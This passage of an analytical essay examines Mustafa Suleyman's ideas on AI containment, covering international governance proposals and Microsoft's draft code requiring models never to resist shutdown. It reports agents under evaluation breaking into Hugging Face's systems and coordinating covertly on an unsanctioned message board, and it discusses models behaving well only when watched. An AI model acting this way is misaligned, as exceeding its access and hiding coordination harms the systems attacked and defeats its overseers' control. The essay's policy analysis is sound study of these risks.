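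It is hard to know how much a takedown would achieve. When the book came out, Suleyman told Axios that people could keep control of even an open model, because the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". But that same week, he agreed that restricting open models is like catching rain.

Removing the file from the main websites would stop casual users, but not someone who already had a copy. The model's size would help for a while, because the largest models need hardware that few people own, and cloud companies could refuse to run this one. But Bremmer and Suleyman expected open developers to match leading models within two or three years, and powerful models to run on smartphones soon. The board's order would therefore give governments time, which they would need to use to tighten the checks on DNA.

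### Should companies sign?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. Letting AI companies sign international agreements seems to make this more likely, and Suleyman was running an AI company when he proposed the idea.

Bremmer and Suleyman see the danger, but reply that states would keep their veto, governments would handle some matters alone, and independent voices would also have seats. They add that governments have tried keeping their distance. Regulators gave earlier technology companies so much leeway that the companies overstepped, and the regulators then reacted harshly. Bremmer and Suleyman think this helped neither the companies nor the public.

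The veto is a weak safeguard because it lets a government block a bad rule, but a captured regulator can do as much harm by never proposing a good one. The essay's own model from finance, the Financial Stability Board, also gives companies a smaller role. Its members are central bankers, finance ministries and regulators, not the banks they worry about. Governments need to know what AI companies know, but auditors with direct access could find this out without giving the companies a say in the rules. A company's signature would add its own commitment, which could be useful in countries with weak laws.

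### Can the rules be watertight?

If one gap is enough for disaster, the regimes in "The AI Power Paradox" must have no gaps, a standard that arms control has never met. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built a bomb.

Bremmer and Suleyman's answer is to make joining easy, penalize leaving, and regulate every stage of the supply chain. They don't say what the penalty would be. Loss of access to advanced chips would be an obvious one, but the US already restricts China's supply, so the US has less to take away. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* argues that those restrictions also make Beijing less likely to join.

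The demand for agility makes agreement harder still, since all the members would have to keep accepting new rules. Even people who favour a treaty disagree about where its rules should start to apply. Most proposals set a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, and apply special rules above it. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, the lowest threshold is 10<sup>21</sup> operations and another is 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times higher.

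Bremmer and Suleyman propose a board to respond when something goes wrong, which makes sense only if the world can survive some dangerous models getting past the regimes. If they really meant that one such failure ruins everything, their plan would be hopeless. It would be better to drop the demand for watertight rules and judge the regimes by how many dangerous models they stop and how quickly the board deals with the others.

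### What has become of the proposals

The scientific panel has made the most progress, probably because it requires the least of governments. Suleyman (2023), writing with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors included Bremmer, Schmidt and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

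Suleyman and Schmidt proposed giving IPAIS no power to regulate or make policy. They argued that it would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of primary research and policy proposals. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. But until governments passed disclosure laws, the panel would depend on what companies chose to share.

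Bremmer served on the UN's AI advisory body, launched that October, whose final report in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel. The UN General Assembly established one in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Like IPAIS, the panel informs governments without telling them what to do, but it covers AI's benefits and social effects as well as safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority if they don't balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

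The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a panel partly to settle what AI is, which is evidently still an open question.

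The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, whereas the IPCC takes years over each major assessment. In the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident didn't guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, however, so it can't supply the facts for much of what an arms-control arrangement would cover.

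No such arrangement exists. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks. The statement set out a principle and contained nothing that inspectors could verify.

There is no Geotechnology Stability Board either. The nearest recent proposal came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, Suleyman's co-founder at DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he also took his model from financial regulation, in this case FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street firms under government oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their leading models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the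 tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Suleyman made a related proposal in September 2026, telling Fortune that laboratories should disclose their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*).

Hassabis's plan is easier to start than the Geotechnology Stability Board because it needs only one government. It would also catch a dangerous model before release, while the Stability Board's takedown power applies afterwards. The plan's industry funding carries a risk of capture, which Hassabis tries to limit by giving independent members a majority on its board. Amodei would instead give a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration the power to block unsafe models.

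Hassabis wants his rules to cover open models from any country. Washington could enforce those rules against American companies and websites, but a developer abroad could still post a model on a foreign site. Hassabis told Axios that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

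## What has Suleyman made of containment at Microsoft?

Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024, along with most of Inflection's staff, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Since then he has mostly used "containment" to mean a developer keeping a particular AI system within limits, which is narrower than the book's sense of a society keeping control of a technology.

### From a technology to a system

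Suleyman set out the narrower sense in his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). There, to "contain" means to "secure and control" an AI system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He pairs containment with alignment, which he describes as making the system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. A bank that hires honest cashiers relies on something like alignment, and if it also limits how much cash each cashier can reach, it is using containment in this narrower sense.

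Suleyman still gives society a role in containment. He writes in the same essay that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to take part, and that the work never ends, because a self-improving system needs containing again after each improvement. He also still sometimes uses the older meaning, as in Roland Berger's *AI and society*, an interview he gave as head of Microsoft AI.

Containment could succeed in the narrower sense and still fail in the book's. Microsoft could, for example, keep perfect control of its own models while hundreds of other developers released models with no controls.

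In January 2026 Suleyman argued that limits on a system's power to act must come before alignment. The case for this order is fairly strong. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals, but an agent without the password to a bank account can't empty the account, whatever its goals are. But people want AI agents because they can do things. Each permission that makes an agent more useful also loosens the limits on it, and customers will keep asking for more permissions.

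The limits may also fail. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. This supports Suleyman's view that developers can't rely on AI to behave well. It also casts doubt on containment, because the agents got out even though they were far from superintelligent.

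### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. In 2023 he thought the obsession with it was a "seismic distraction" from practical questions. Two years later he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft and put himself in charge. Days earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue human-level AI on its own.

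He calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works on specific human problems, has limited autonomy and stays subordinate to people. In an article carried by interest.co.nz, he says the project is about avoiding "at all costs, an unbounded entity with total autonomy."

Suleyman describes three uses for it: an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical care and cheap clean energy. Medicine is his main example. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges for its readers, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at best and ordered more expensive tests.

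He claims that a series of systems like this, each built for one domain, poses "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He doesn't explain why, but the reasons are fairly clear. Developers can specify what a diagnostic system should do and test it on cases with known answers. It needs a patient's records and a way to request tests, but not a bank account or permission to change its own code, so developers can withhold both. Its mistakes will mostly be wrong diagnoses, which a doctor has some chance of catching.

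How much a system's narrowness helps to contain it depends on what makes it narrow. DeepMind's AlphaFold can only predict the shapes of proteins. MAI-DxO, by contrast, is a layer of software that gets general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's o3, to work through a medical case like a panel of doctors. The software is narrow, but the model underneath can still write code or discuss chemistry. Its developer still has to contain it, because anyone who got hold of it without the medical software could use those other abilities.

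A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own domain. A medical superintelligence would presumably contain a great deal of information about what makes people ill. Suleyman and Bremmer's own example of omni-use reflects the same worry.

Some of what Microsoft is building isn't narrow. The companion is supposed to help people learn, organize their lives and get things done, which covers most of what anyone uses AI for. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) also advertises the division's models. The transcription, voice and image models fit Suleyman's description well enough, but the site also offers MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for complex problems, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which can carry out programming tasks as an agent. It is odd to count programming as a limited domain, since, as Suleyman told Herrera, "If you can write code, you can create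 all kinds of applications and systems."

So the argument from narrow domains offers little help with general models. That leaves the other half of humanist superintelligence, the restrictions on autonomy. These could work on a general model, but Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments will have to solve together. His book raises the same problem of rivals who won't hold back.

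### A code for Microsoft's models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Suleyman described to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. The code's one overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control").

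The shutdown rule follows from this ranking. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, and it must communicate in ways people can understand, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Any violation of the code also counts as a failure, even if the model completes its task. Suppose an agent asked to repair a database finds that it can do so only by using a colleague's password. Under the code, it should stop and report that it couldn't do the job. This rule is sensible for systems that developers reward for finishing tasks, because shutdown and missing permissions are both obstacles to finishing.

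The code also contains outright prohibitions. Microsoft's models mustn't help anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight.

By Suleyman's own distinction, though, most of this is alignment rather than containment. Training a model to follow a rule against resisting shutdown makes it disposed to accept being switched off, but doesn't give anyone the means to switch it off. The rule fails if the training fails, or if it works only when the model detects signs of being watched. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closer to containment in October, when he argued that companies should treat advanced models as if they were already compromised and build in containment and emergency shutdown controls (GadgetBond's *Satya Nadella says AI models need built-in safeguards from the start* (2026)).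 Those controls would have to work even if a model didn't follow the code.

Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training when it opened the public consultation. It plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and to use it for models from 2027. The code will apply only to Microsoft's own models and, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, doesn't bind those it hosts for other developers. That is a large gap, because Microsoft's cloud customers can also use models from OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

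### Ten steps again

Suleyman returned to the format of the book's last chapter in a 2026 essay, "AI Containment: 10 practical steps". His introduction to it on his website says that this was the year "AI agents started testing the walls". He proposes ten areas of focus as a starting point, and says that "provable verification" will make containment an engineering discipline "rather than rhetoric".

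Verification belongs with the book's first two steps, technical safety and audits, and makes both more demanding. The red-teaming the book recommends can show that a system is dangerous, but a system may pass only because the tests missed the danger. A proof would rule out a whole class of failures.

Such proofs look more feasible for containment than for alignment. In 2009 Australian researchers proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Software that limits which files and networks an AI agent can reach is similar, so proofs about it look feasible. Nobody has a specification for good behaviour, so it is hard even to state what a proof of alignment would prove. This is probably the best argument for Suleyman's decision to put containment first, since engineers may be able to verify an AI's containment long before they can verify its alignment.

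But a proof that a system contains an agent covers only what people thought to specify. It wouldn't help if an administrator gave the agent the wrong permissions, or if the agent persuaded someone to do what it couldn't do itself. Nor does proving one company's system secure constrain a rival that doesn't use proofs. The book proposes alliances and movements to deal with such rivals.

### Disclosure, and a line he won't cross

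Suleyman used his interview with Herrera, published the day he released the code, to call for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had gone further by committing Anthropic to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents.

Suleyman replied that laboratories had floated this idea for years, but that someone still had to find a neutral third party, define what an embedded evaluator would do, decide when the work would begin and settle the details with regulators. These are real difficulties, but none seems to need years more discussion. AVERI's audit involving Google DeepMind suggests that a company that wants an outside evaluator can find one, and Microsoft could invite evaluators in on a trial basis and work out the details from there.

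On 30 November 2026 Suleyman said that AI which cannot be aligned should not be built. This is stricter than his essay of a year before, which said that no one he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, but still wanted humanist superintelligence to serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research." In that essay, limits were meant to make the benefits available while alignment remained unsolved. He now treats alignment as a condition of building the system at all, and containment as an extra protection.

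Suleyman's new position rules out building systems that cannot be aligned, but the word "cannot" makes the rule weak. Ten failed attempts to align a system don't prove that the eleventh will fail, so a developer could accept the rule and keep building indefinitely. A stricter rule would forbid building a system until its developer had shown that it could be aligned. That would match the burden of proof that Suleyman and Bremmer wanted to put on developers in 2023.

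Any such rule must also set how much risk is too much. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than 10 per cent. Suleyman told Herrera that this was "not really a helpful frame". He may be right that the number is little better than a guess, but if he won't use probabilities, he needs another way to say when Microsoft should stop.

### Is he building what he says must be contained?

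The obvious charge against Suleyman is that he warns about superintelligence while leading a team that is trying to build it. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes Microsoft's draft code, which calls "containing, controlling, and aligning" such systems one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced. Microsoft is helping to create that challenge, and it also gains if governments and customers see its models as the safe ones.

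Suleyman replies that the people who build a technology have to shape it, as he also argued for Inflection in 2023. The argument has some merit, because he can have a shutdown rule trained into every model his division makes, while an outside critic's rule has no effect until a developer adopts it. He also says publicly that his team is "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits."

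Suleyman's argument could be right despite his conflict of interest, but his statements are weak evidence of his sincerity because a cynical builder would make them too. Much of Microsoft's restraint so far is weak evidence for a similar reason. Businesses prefer software that follows their instructions and stops when they want it to, so Microsoft would have commercial reasons to build controllable AI even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

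Restraint that costs Microsoft money would be better evidence. Microsoft could hold back a finished model while a competitor sold a similar one, or announce in advance which test results would make it stop training. It could let outside evaluators publish their findings without needing its approval. It could also require the models it hosts to meet the shutdown rule, and turn away developers who refused. The revised code will be a smaller test, because businesses that want more capable agents may have used the consultation to ask for looser rules.

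An agreement with competitors would bind Microsoft more tightly than a code it can rewrite on its own. That week, Sam Altman had said the laboratories would soon announce a collaboration on safety. When Herrera asked whether Microsoft was involved in any such pact, Suleyman declined to say.
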